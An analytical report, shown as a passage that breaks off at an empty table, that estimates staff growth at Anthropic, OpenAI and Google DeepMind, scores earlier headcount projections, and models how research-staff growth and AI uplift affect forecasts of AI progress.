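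The same article allows a rough estimate of Anthropic's headcount in September 2025. Revenue per employee was $1.4 million over the twelve months to that date. Total revenue was $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. If revenue grew at a constant rate throughout, it was about $2.8 billion over those twelve months, which implies about 2,000 employees. Headcount would then have grown by close to 2.7x a year both before and after September 2025. Growth was faster in 2023, at 3.5x, but Anthropic had only a few hundred employees then. Its staff has grown 62-fold since the start of that year.

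OpenAI's figures are less reliable because they come from a press report, not a company announcement. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean adding about 12 people a day. Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (March 23, 2026) attributes the report to two people with direct knowledge of the plan.

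If OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026, its staff had grown about 2.1x a year since late 2023, and reaching the planned 8,000 by December would continue that pace almost exactly. But if it had 4,500 at the start of the year, the plan implies growth of only 1.8x in 2026. This uncertainty is common in press figures, and Epoch AI warns that a staff count may be months old when published. No public count since March shows whether OpenAI is on course for 8,000.

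Google DeepMind is the hardest of the three to measure because it is a division of a larger company. According to Epoch AI's *AI companies*, many OpenAI employees work in support roles whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. DeepMind also relies on Google's sales organisation. A count of 6,700 at DeepMind therefore probably includes a larger proportion of researchers and engineers than the same count at OpenAI would. DeepMind's growth is also hard to interpret because it absorbed Google Brain, another Google research group, so a series that spans the merger would show a jump in staff that did not come from hiring.

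### An extrapolation from 2025

Jeffrey Heninger's *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (2025), written for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, contains the most explicit public projection of staff at frontier labs. Heninger collected past headcounts for each company, estimated a yearly growth factor, and extended the trend to several dates when other forecasters expected very advanced AI.

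| Company | Staff in 2025 | Growth per year | July 2027 | July 2030 | July 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,400 | 2.0x | 26,000 | 210,000 | 1.8 million |
| Anthropic | 2,300 | 2.4x | 11,000 | 160,000 | 2.4 million |
| Google DeepMind | 6,700 | 1.4x | 11,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 |

Heninger wrote that he was extrapolating "recklessly", and he extended the trends to 2047 mainly to show where they break down. By then OpenAI would employ 32 billion people and Anthropic 600 billion. He took the 2033 figures more seriously. Walmart already employs 2.1 million people, and in 2033 the three labs together would need about two thirds as many people as the American technology industry employs today.

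Most of Heninger's headcounts came from market research firms such as RocketReach and LeadIQ. Soon afterwards, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) announced a database that relies on company statements and press reports instead. In a comment under his post, Heninger recalculated the trends from Epoch AI's data, which lowered OpenAI's growth factor to 1.7x and raised Anthropic's to 3x. He now projected that in July 2027 OpenAI would have 7,400 people, the number he had first given for 2025, and Anthropic would have 14,000.

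None of his target dates has arrived, but his trends can be used to calculate headcounts for earlier dates. The post describes a funding round of September 2, 2025 as the latest, and Epoch AI launched its database on September 30, so the calculations below start in mid-September. The starting numbers for the second set of trends are calculated backwards from the July 2027 projections.

| Company and data source | Starting staff | Growth per year | Projection for the latest count | Latest count | Projection for December 2026 |
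|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, market research | 7,400 | 2.0x | 10,600 (March 2026) | 4,500 | 17,600 |
| OpenAI, press | about 2,800 | 1.7x | 3,800 (March 2026) | 4,500 | 5,500 |
| Anthropic, market research | 2,300 | 2.4x | 5,700 (September 2026) | 5,300 | 6,900 |
| Anthropic, press | about 1,900 | 3.0x | 6,100 (September 2026) | 5,300 | 7,700 |
| Google DeepMind, mixed | 6,700 | 1.4x | – | – | 10,200 |

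The original projection for Anthropic was only about 8% too high after a year. If Anthropic's staff has kept growing at 2.7x a year since September 2026, it will number around 6,500 in mid-December, compared with a projection of 6,900. The version that used press data was about 15% too high in September.

The original projection for OpenAI's staff was more than twice the actual figure by March 2026. Even if OpenAI carries out its whole hiring plan, it will end the year with less than half of the 17,600 people projected. It would then have to more than triple its staff in six months to reach the 26,000 projected for July 2027, so that projection is almost certainly wrong. The press version was much closer, at 16% too low in March, but it would be about 30% too low in December if OpenAI reaches 8,000 people.

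### Why the counts disagree

Heninger found that press reports and market research gave similar staff numbers for OpenAI until the end of 2023. After that, the press figures were about half as large. The press figures for Anthropic were also lower, but the gap was narrowing. He could not explain the difference because the market research firms do not publish their methods.

The gap between headcount estimates may come partly from whom each source includes. Epoch AI tries to count only full-time, permanent staff, leaving out workers such as part-time data contractors. Market research firms sometimes collect profiles from LinkedIn, where contractors can list a company as their employer and former staff may not have updated their pages. OpenAI probably has more of both kinds of profile because it is so well known, which would fit its larger gap, but this is a guess.

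Outdated press figures explain some of the remaining gap. If a company doubles its staff every year, a six-month-old figure will be 29% too low. A twofold gap would require figures a full year out of date, which seems too long for a company that journalists follow so closely.

For OpenAI, the evidence favours the lower numbers. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, has cautioned against the higher ones. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* showed OpenAI with far fewer staff than Google DeepMind in 2025, whereas the market research figures put OpenAI ahead, with 7,400 employees to DeepMind's 6,700. OpenAI could hardly have gone from 7,400 employees in September 2025 to 4,500 the next March without mass layoffs that people would have noticed.

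### When the starting figure matters most

Heninger's annual growth factor of 2x for OpenAI was close to the 2.1x calculated from press counts for late 2023 to March 2026. The projection failed because its starting figure, 7,400 people in September 2025, was too high. If OpenAI had half that many, the same growth factor gives about 8,800 in December 2026, fairly near the company's plan.

In a projection of a year or two, an error in the starting number can matter more than an error in the growth rate, which has had little time to compound. Heninger's two projections for OpenAI in July 2027 differ by a factor of 3.5. The starting numbers account for a factor of 2.6 and the growth rates for a factor of 1.3. By 2033 the projections differ by a factor of ten, and the growth rates account for more of that than the starting numbers do.

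Heninger's projection for Anthropic scored well partly because two errors offset each other. If Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in September 2025, he started roughly 15% too high and then underestimated growth somewhat. At 2.7x a year, Anthropic would reach about 11,100 people in July 2027, almost exactly his projection of 11,000. If that growth continued, its headcount would then exceed his trend by a growing margin.

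Changing Heninger's methods can alter his projections for later dates by more than the factor of roughly two that he estimated. Some of his sources gave only a month or a year for their headcounts, so he had to assign exact dates himself, and he found that different choices could change a growth factor by up to 0.4. If OpenAI's true growth factor were 2.4x instead of 2x, its projected staff in 2033 would be about four times as large. Using only press data cut OpenAI's 2033 projection from 1.8 million people to 180,000 and raised Anthropic's from 2.4 million to 9.4 million.

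### Could the labs afford to keep hiring?

Heninger did not expect a hard limit on the supply of employees before 2033, but he expected shortages of particular skills. He was more worried about money. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had together raised about $114 billion, and the total was growing 2.2x to 3.5x a year at each company. On those trends, they would have raised the equivalent of over 60% of all American venture capital by July 2027, and more than the world's total wealth by 2033. For the trends to last that long, AI itself would have to create much of that wealth. OpenAI's projections of $100 billion or $125 billion in revenue for 2029 were also far below the $1.4 trillion it would reach if its past growth continued.

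Since then, Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than he had reason to expect. The company had projected 2027 revenue of $12 billion in its base case and $34.5 billion in its high case. In the twelve months to September 2026, its revenue was already about $35 billion ($6.6 million per employee, with 5,300 employees), which is above the high case for 2027.

Anthropic's personnel expenses have fallen as a share of its revenue. EconoTimes reports that they were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, up 486% from a year earlier, which implies about $540 million in the first half of 2025. They fell from 46% of revenue to 19% over that year, even though the company's staff grew to well over twice its earlier size. Anthropic could still run short of money for computing, which cost it $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but the cost of employees gives it little reason to stop hiring soon.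 This conclusion may not hold for OpenAI, which has published less about its finances.

### Have research staff doubled every year?

None of the three companies appears to have a reliable public count of its research staff, as opposed to all employees. The closest figure is Lifland's recollection that Anthropic's research staff has been roughly tripling.

Total headcount still limits how fast research staff can plausibly grow. At Anthropic, where the total grows 2.7x a year, research staff could double even if their share of employees fell from 40% to 30% within the year. At OpenAI, if the total grows 2.1x, research staff can double only if their share barely falls, for instance from 40% to 38%. If OpenAI's total grows only 1.8x in 2026, the share would have to rise for research staff to double.

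Job postings suggest that research's share of staff is falling. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the open roles at several labs in early March 2026. Sales and related work was the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while jobs helping customers adopt AI made up 11% and 17%, respectively.

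Suppose that new employees divide among jobs in the same proportions as the postings. The growth of research staff then depends on how large a share of employees they were at the start:

research growth factor = 1 + (g − 1) · p / s

g is the growth factor of total staff, p is the share of added employees who do research, and s is researchers' initial share of staff. The table uses growth from about 2,000 to 5,300 people for Anthropic and from 4,500 to a planned 8,000 for OpenAI.

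| Researchers' share of staff at the start | Anthropic, 12% of added staff in research | OpenAI, 7% of added staff in research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0x | 1.5x |
| 20% | 2.0x | 1.3x |
| 30% | 1.7x | 1.2x |
| 40% | 1.5x | 1.1x |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's research staff doubled in the year to September 2026 only if researchers were at most a fifth of its employees at the start of that year. For OpenAI's research staff to have doubled, researchers would have to have been about a twentieth of its employees at the start, which is hard to believe of a company that began as a research laboratory.

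The table probably understates the growth of research, perhaps by a lot. Labs employ many research engineers, who build and run experiments, and may list some of their jobs under engineering instead of research. Labs can also hire several people through one research listing, or approach well-known researchers without advertising a job. Postings from one week in March are also a poor sample of a year's hiring. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which would allow a better estimate of the mix of roles.

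The evidence suggests that a yearly doubling of research staff is plausible at Anthropic but doubtful at OpenAI. Lifland's tripling looks somewhat high for 2026, because research staff would have to grow faster than the company as a whole even though most of the advertised jobs were in other work. Tripling is easier to believe for 2023, when Anthropic's whole staff grew 3.5x.

### Assumed growth and actual growth

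METR's assumed doubling from 2026 is below Anthropic's total growth, close to OpenAI's and well above the 1.4x that Heninger estimated for DeepMind. A growth assumption for "the leading company" can therefore look too low or too high, depending partly on which of the three is in the lead.

Lab headcounts are a poor test of Davidson's much lower growth rates, because his rates describe the whole field. He guesses that there are 20,000 good software researchers, so growth of 22% would add 4,400 in the first year. Anthropic added about 3,300 employees of every kind in the year to September 2026. If a quarter of them did research, that would be less than a fifth of the 4,400.

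Davidson also measures research in dollars, but Anthropic's spending on staff has grown much faster than its headcount. Personnel expenses rose 5.9-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while headcount rose perhaps 2.7-fold, so the expense per employee more than doubled. Most of the increase was stock-based pay. Someone who used payroll spending to measure Anthropic's research labour would conclude that it had grown about twice as fast as headcount.

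| Assumption | What it covers | Assumed growth | Closest actual growth | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heninger, OpenAI | All staff | 2x a year from 7,400 | About 2.1x a year, late 2023 to March 2026 | Rate about right; projection more than twice too high |
| Heninger, OpenAI with press data | All staff | 1.7x a year | About 2.1x a year, late 2023 to March 2026 | 16% too low in March 2026 |
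| Heninger, Anthropic | All staff | 2.4x a year from 2,300 | 2.7x a year, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 8% too high in September 2026 |
| Heninger, Anthropic with press data | All staff | 3x a year | 2.7x a year, end of 2024 to September 2026 | About 15% too high in September 2026 |
| Heninger, Google DeepMind | All staff | 1.4x a year from 6,700 | No count after 2025 | Cannot be scored yet |
| OpenAI's reported plan | All staff | 4,500 to 8,000 by the end of 2026 | No count after March 2026 | Cannot be scored yet |
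| Lifland, Anthropic | Research staff | About 3x a year in recent years | 2.7x a year for all staff | No research count; probably high for 2026 |
| METR, 2026 to 2029 | Human research labour, probably at the leading company | 2x a year | 2.7x at Anthropic and about 2.1x at OpenAI, for all staff | Believable for Anthropic, doubtful for OpenAI; cannot be scored yet |
| METR, from 2029 | Human research labour, probably at the leading company | 1.1x a year | – | Cannot be scored yet |
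| Lifland and Jurkovic | Human part of progress at the leading company | Halved from about 2028 if no superhuman coder exists | – | Cannot be scored yet |
| Davidson, software R&D | Whole field, in dollars after inflation | 1.22x a year, then 1.28x after wake-up | No matching count | Lab headcounts cannot test it |

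## How much does the assumed growth rate change a forecast?

In most forecasts, the assumed growth rate of research staff changes the predicted date by only a few months. At the midpoints of METR's parameter ranges, a hiring slowdown in 2029 would put AI progress about two months behind by 2032 and ten months behind by 2039. The delay would be several times as long if progress depends more on researchers, and less on compute, than METR assumes.

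### Published tests

The appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast lists how much each of Lifland's May 2025 revisions moved the median date for a superhuman coder. Each estimate comes from 5,000 simulations and could be off by a month or two.

| Change | Task-length method | Benchmark method |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| New path for labour growth | No change | 4 months later |
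| New path for compute growth | No change | 2 months later |
| All changes, including several others | 18 months later | 15 months later |

The labour path probably affected the two methods differently because their medians fell on different sides of the slowdown. Before the revision, the task-length method had a median of August 2027, and the benchmark method had a median of December 2028. The slowdown starts in 2028, so it can't delay simulations that finish before then. The slowdown presumably delayed the slowest simulations by more than four months, but a median doesn't show that.

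The four-month difference also probably understates the full effect of slower hiring, because the April version already halved the human part of progress from about 2028. The test therefore compares two slowdowns, rather than a slowdown with no slowdown.

In the second test, from December 2025, the AI Futures Project compared its new model with the task-length method from *AI 2027*. With every parameter at its median value, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower growth in compute and labour accounts for one year of that delay, only about a fifth, and the forecasters give no separate figure for labour. The new model also assumes that AI's help with research has a smaller effect, which accounts for about two years. The rest comes from adding experiment compute to the model and from other parameter changes.

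A year is not much compared with how far these forecasters revise their own estimates. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

The sensitivity analysis in METR's note varies one parameter at a time and draws the others from their ranges. It almost certainly holds labour growth fixed, because the note gives only one path for it. Varying labour's share of the combined exponent, α/(α + ζ), has only a modest effect on the date of 99% automation. The date depends most on β, which sets how quickly improvements become harder to find, and on how fast better AI leads to more automation. Raising β to 0.9 moves the forecast from 2032 to 2034.

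### A worked example

METR's equation can isolate the effect of labour if AI's share of the work stays fixed. Since R must grow in proportion to S^β for software growth to stay steady, long-run progress follows a simple formula:

software growth = (α · labour growth + ζ · compute growth) / β

The growth rates here are continuous, so a yearly doubling is a growth rate of ln 2, or 0.693. METR's range for labour's share has a midpoint of 0.235, and its range for α + ζ has a midpoint of 0.9. Multiplying the two midpoints gives an α of 0.2115, which leaves 0.6885 for ζ. The midpoint for β is 0.65.

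| Step | Labour doubles each year | Labour grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's contribution, α · labour growth | 0.2115 × 0.693 = 0.147 | 0.2115 × 0.095 = 0.020 |
| Compute's contribution at 2.6x a year, ζ · compute growth | 0.6885 × 0.956 = 0.658 | 0.6885 × 0.956 = 0.658 |
| Growth of research input | 0.805 | 0.678 |
| Growth of software efficiency, after dividing by 0.65 | 1.238 | 1.043 |
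| Yearly growth factor | 3.4x | 2.8x |

Cutting labour growth from 100% to 10% a year lowers long-run software progress from about 3.4x to 2.8x a year, a 16% drop in the continuous growth rate. This is an illustration, not METR's own forecast, in which automation keeps rising and compute growth slows after 2029.

The assumed growth rate has a modest effect on a forecast because labour has a small exponent and compute grows faster. Doubling the staff raises research input by 16%, while a year's growth in compute raises it by 93%. METR starts software progress at 5x a year, and staff would have to grow more than sixfold every year to sustain that pace if automation stayed fixed.

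Estimates of current software progress differ by more than the gap between 3.4x and 2.8x. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates 3.5x, and METR assumes 5x. These figures don't all measure the same thing, but uncertainty about which one to use affects a forecast more than the hiring rate does.

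The effect on AI capabilities is smaller still, because compute also improves them directly. In METR's model, automation depends on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency. With compute growing 2.6x a year, the labour slowdown reduces long-run growth in effective compute from about 9x to 7.4x a year, which is a 9% reduction in the continuous growth rate.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of labour's part in the AI Futures Project's one-year delay. If labour growth falls from 2x to 1.1x a year and compute growth from 2.6x to 2x, as in METR's paths around 2029 and 2030, labour accounts for about a quarter of the lost growth in effective compute. If the AI Futures Project's revisions had similar proportions, slower hiring would explain about three months of the delay. That is only a guess, since the AI Futures Project's model treats labour differently.

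### How much does progress depend on researchers?

METR's range for labour's share, 0.12 to 0.35, is an educated guess, and some published estimates are much higher. The table holds α + ζ at 0.9, β at 0.65 and compute growth at 2.6x a year, and varies only the split of the combined exponent between labour and compute.

| Labour's share of the exponent | Software growth if labour doubles | Software growth if labour grows 10% | Fall in continuous growth rate |
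|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (bottom of METR's range) | 3.6x | 3.3x | 8% |
| 0.235 (midpoint) | 3.4x | 2.8x | 16% |
| 0.35 (top of METR's range) | 3.3x | 2.5x | 24% |
| 0.67 (estimate for OpenAI) | 2.9x | 1.7x | 51% |
| 0.80 (estimate from US research organisations) | 2.8x | 1.4x | 64% |

If labour doubles every year, its share has little effect on the forecast, because labour and compute both grow quickly. Software growth changes only from 3.6x to 3.3x across METR's range of labour shares. But the loss from a hiring slowdown triples across that range, from 8% to 24%. METR's finding that labour's share has little effect is therefore weak evidence that the growth rate of labour has little effect.

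The 0.80 comes from *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025), which models AI output as a product of computing resources and the number of people in relevant occupations, each raised to a power. Economic theory implies that in a competitive market, labour's exponent equals the share of an industry's output that goes to workers' pay. That share is about 0.8 at American research and development organisations, which leaves an exponent of 0.2 for computing. This low exponent would help explain why papers and patents have doubled only every ten years while computing resources doubled roughly every two.

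Douglas and Verstyuk's model fits several long-run measures of AI progress reasonably well, even though they didn't choose the exponent to fit them. However, the pay figure describes research organisations in general, most of which spend far less on computing than a frontier lab. The model also assumes that AI uses a constant fraction of all computing. They doubt this assumption because Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Recent benchmark scores have also improved much faster than papers and patents, with doubling times of about two and a half to three years.

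The same reasoning gives a much lower number for a frontier lab. In the first half of 2026, personnel accounted for 26% of Anthropic's combined spending on people and computing, which is close to the midpoint of METR's range. The comparison is crude because the personnel figure includes sales staff and the computing figure includes the cost of serving customers. Still, Anthropic's share seems more relevant to a frontier lab than the average for all research organisations.

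The OpenAI estimate of 0.67 is harder to dismiss because it concerns a frontier lab. It comes from Ho and Whitfill, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses it in an appendix to check whether leaving out researchers distorts its forecasts of time horizon. Time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. In the main model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizon. When the appendix adds researchers and assumes OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year, the same cut in compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45%.

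If halving compute growth removes 45% of the total, compute must supply about 90% of it and staff growth about 10%. So even with an exponent this high, stopping staff growth completely would slow capabilities growth by only about a tenth. This is less than the 51% in the table because compute raises capabilities directly as well as through research, OpenAI's staff grew more slowly than a yearly doubling, and the appendix uses a weaker overall response to research input than METR does.

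### Can compute replace researchers?

All these calculations assume that the exponents stay constant, however much compute each researcher has. Lifland objected to this assumption because it implies that a fixed staff with unlimited compute would make unlimited progress. In a model where labour and compute can't fully replace each other, people become more valuable as compute per person rises.

The AI Futures Model's median setting treats compute and labour as slight complements, with a substitution parameter of −0.15 according to METR. With that setting and no further automation, labour's share of the exponent would rise from 0.235 to about 0.37 as compute per employee grows 70-fold on METR's path to 2035. A hiring slowdown would therefore matter more each year. Kwa replies that the ratio of compute to labour changes much less once AI workers count as labour, so the simpler assumption does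 little harm. This is reasonable if AI systems can do the work that additional people would have done. Cunningham and colleagues point out that research could run short of people if AI helps with only some parts of it, for example because it lacks research taste.

The evidence doesn't settle how well compute can replace labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In its baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to zero and neither can replace the other. The paper describes its data on research compute and wages as limited.

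An elasticity near zero could make the hiring rate matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether researchers or compute are scarce. If compute is plentiful and researchers are scarce, research input can grow only as fast as the staff, and with 10% staff growth METR's other midpoints would give software progress of just 14% a year. But if each useful experiment needs ever more compute, researchers may already be waiting for machines, and hiring more of them would achieve little. The alternative model seems closer to this second case, since it raises the compute requirement because frontier experiments keep getting larger.

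### Is there a limit to how many researchers a project can use?

A constant exponent also implies that every doubling of staff raises research input by the same percentage. With an α of 0.2115, the increase is 16% whether staff grows from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers or from one million to two million. Trammell finds this implausible at very large numbers, because some research steps have to wait for others no matter how many people are available.

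Trammell proposes that useful research input equals the available research effort or the amount that current tools allow people to divide up, coordinate and recombine, whichever is smaller. Extra researchers therefore help only while effort is below the limit set by the tools. Once effort exceeds that limit, slower hiring would not reduce useful input until the tools improve.

He thinks a lack of research effort has usually been the tighter limit in the past, so a lab that grows from 1,000 researchers to 8,000 may still be below the ceiling. The ceiling matters more for forecasts with millions of AI researchers, but he doesn't estimate where it is and says hardly anyone has studied it.

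One experiment he suggests would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. This would help separate two effects that are mixed together in historical data. Researchers get in each other's way, which reduces α, and improvements become harder to find as the field advances, which raises β. The results might overstate how well human teams scale, though, because AI agents can share code and results without the months of training that new employees need.

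### When compute growth slows too

Labour matters more when compute grows slowly, because it accounts for a larger share of the growth in research input. The next table uses METR's midpoints again and changes only the growth of compute.

| Compute growth | Software growth if labour doubles | Software growth if labour grows 10% | Fall in continuous growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6x a year | 3.4x | 2.8x | 16% |
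| 2x a year | 2.6x | 2.1x | 20% |
| 1.25x a year | 1.6x | 1.3x | 42% |

In the early 2030s, when METR expects compute to grow about 2x a year, the hiring slowdown would therefore reduce software growth by about a fifth. The 42% would apply only if compute growth collapsed much earlier than METR expects.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* notes that compute growth and hiring may well slow together, since both depend on investment. In its forecast, if both slow by half, the growth of time horizon does too. The slowdown in compute alone would reduce that growth by 45%, so slower hiring adds about 5 percentage points to the loss.

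The slowdown in compute growth can cause long delays. The paper compares OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, with a continuation of the past trend. Under OpenAI's projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the past trend. Delays are larger for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

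### How the delay builds up

A labour slowdown has little effect at first, because software progress takes time to settle at its new rate. In the final table, software progress starts at METR's 5x a year in January 2026, automation stays fixed, and compute growth stays at 2.6x. Labour follows METR's path, which slows in 2029. The delay is how much later effective compute reaches the level it would have had on a given date if labour had kept doubling.

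| Start of year | Delay at METR's midpoint (labour's share 0.235) | Delay with the OpenAI estimate (labour's share 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 days | 1 month |
| 2032 | 2 months | 7 months |
| 2035 | 5 months | 1.5 years |
| 2039 | 10 months | 3 years |

A forecaster who expects automated research by 2030 can largely ignore the slowdown date, whichever exponent is right. For someone who expects it in the late 2030s, slower hiring is either a minor correction or one of the larger uncertainties in the forecast, depending on the exponent. The right-hand column probably overstates the delay because it combines the OpenAI share with METR's stronger overall response to research input. Both columns also assume that labour would otherwise double every year through the 2030s, which the labs could hardly manage without running out of suitable people.

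## What does headcount measure once AI does part of the research?

Once AI systems do part of the research, headcount measures only the human part of research labour. If a lab doubles its research staff in a year and AI also doubles what each researcher gets done, research labour quadruples while headcount only doubles. The delay calculations above assume that AI's share of the work stays fixed, but in the forecasts that share keeps rising.

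### Effective labour

METR's note treats AI research as a large set of tasks, of which AI has automated a share f. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each gets more of their time, and labour L becomes effective labour of L/(1−f). Suppose 1,000 researchers divide their time equally among ten tasks, which gives each task the equivalent of 100 people. If AI takes over five, the other five get the equivalent of 200 people each.

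METR assumes that AI does its tasks too fast to delay the research, and that extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. Research can then go only as fast as people finish their own tasks, and in this example output doubles. Engineers use the name Amdahl's law for the rule that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time.

The note puts f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which multiplies human labour by 1.33 to 2. The table shows how long a lab would have to keep hiring to get the same increase.

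| Share of tasks automated | Effective labour | Hiring needed if staff double yearly | Hiring needed if staff grow 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33x | 5 months | 3 years |
| 50% | 2x | 1 year | 7 years |
| 75% | 4x | 2 years | 15 years |
| 90% | 10x | 3.3 years | 24 years |
| 99% | 100x | 6.6 years | 48 years |

After METR's slowdown in 2029, even modest progress in automation would outweigh years of hiring. But headcount always matters in this model because it multiplies staff by automation. Having 10% more people means 10% more effective labour, even when AI does 99% of the tasks. Between January 2026 and mid-2032, the median date for 99% automation, the automation multiplier rises about 62-fold (six doublings) and staff grow about 11-fold (three and a half doublings). Hiring therefore still supplies more than a third of the doublings in effective labour.

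The AI Futures Model instead allows a little substitution between coding tasks, so more AI work on the automated tasks partly makes up for a shortage of human work on the others. The substitution parameter is −2, on a scale where minus infinity means no substitution and 1 means that tasks can fully replace one another. If AI could do unlimited work on half the tasks, this setting would multiply coding labour by 2.8, compared with 2 if there were no substitution. The gain in the model is smaller at first because the model assumes that AI initially does its tasks only somewhat faster than people.

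A bigger difference is that in the AI Futures Model, AI eventually automates all coding. After that, extra human coders add almost nothing, while people who are good at choosing experiments still matter until AI matches them at it. A headcount that combines the two groups would therefore become misleading well before humans stop contributing to research.

### How much of the research does AI do?

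Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so any bias those models have in judging Claude's work would affect it.

Anthropic's 26% probably measures something much narrower than f, because AI can save a researcher a lot of time without leading the work. Using the 26% as f would give a multiplier of 1.35, but the same conversion gives only 1.01 for February, a month after METR put the multiplier at 1.33 or more. The figure's rapid rise shows that Claude has moved from assisting with some projects to leading them, but not how much research labour grew.

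OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures working time instead of headcount. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human total. If an agent's day counted as equal to a person's, the agents would multiply OpenAI's research labour by 4.1, about as much as doubling its staff every year for two years. That is surely too generous, because someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

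Spending has grown even faster. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used over $600 of agent work a day, valued at the prices outside customers pay. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this usage had recently been doubling about every month, based on fits that look for breaks in a trend. The recent trend may be mostly a single jump. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart as flat at around $150–165 into July, then climbing steeply to about $600 by late August, and guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A more expensive model would also raise the total even if it did no more work. And if usage kept doubling every month for a year, the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million of agent work a day.

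### How much faster does AI make researchers?

A workforce model has to account for how much AI increases researchers' output, and estimates of that increase differ widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people across the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

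The speedup from AI may have been a lot lower than reported, because people are poor judges of their own speed. A METR trial in early 2025 randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) has also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

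A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, as the AI Futures Project notes in its mid-2026 update. METR thought this was too low, since people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Trials have also become expensive because working without AI now takes so much longer. As a cheaper alternative, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of coding-agent sessions by seven of its own technical staff. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared that with the time the staff spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, but they apply only to tasks for which staff chose to use the agent, presumably the ones where it helps most.

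Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to infer how much AI raises researchers' productivity from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only that half. In the simplest model, their overall output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

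Uplift comes out between 2.75x and 2.9x whether code substitutes well or poorly for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers will spend less time coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding far faster, about 23x in one of Kwa's cases. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code substitutes well, researchers will spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour, around 5x, is enough to produce the same amount of code.

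The eightfold figure is the weak point. AI may write longer code for the same function, and researchers may ask for tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. If we correct for length with a rough figure from METR's early trial, and assume AI helps less with important code, uplift falls to about 1.8–2.1x. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x for coding and Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labour are similar. A range of 1.5x to 3x for mid-2026 seems more believable than the figures from either the trials or the poll.

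Ignoring uplift would distort estimates of the return to research. If software efficiency triples in a year while staff double, the return based on headcount is 1.6, as calculated earlier. But if uplift also doubles, effective labour quadruples and the return is only 0.8. Using headcount alone would then make research look productive enough to sustain an acceleration when it wasn't.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

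Doubling every researcher's speed should help more than doubling the number of researchers, because extra people partly get in one another's way, while faster people finish each step sooner. Modellers call adding people a parallel increase and speeding them up a serial one. The hiring equivalents in the table above treat all uplift as parallel, so they may understate its value.

Doubling researchers' speed accelerates research more than doubling their number, but it is unclear by how much. At the midpoint of METR's ranges, doubling the staff speeds up research by 16%. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling everyone's speed accelerates research by 46%, which would take a sixfold increase in staff in METR's model. Part of that gap may arise because the two models treat compute differently, so the sixfold figure is only a rough guide.

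Forecasters also disagree about how much serial uplift would double the overall pace of AI progress. The last column of the table applies each answer to a smaller speed-up of 1.8x.

| Source of the estimate | Uplift needed to double progress | Uplift needed for 1.8x progress |
|---|---|---|
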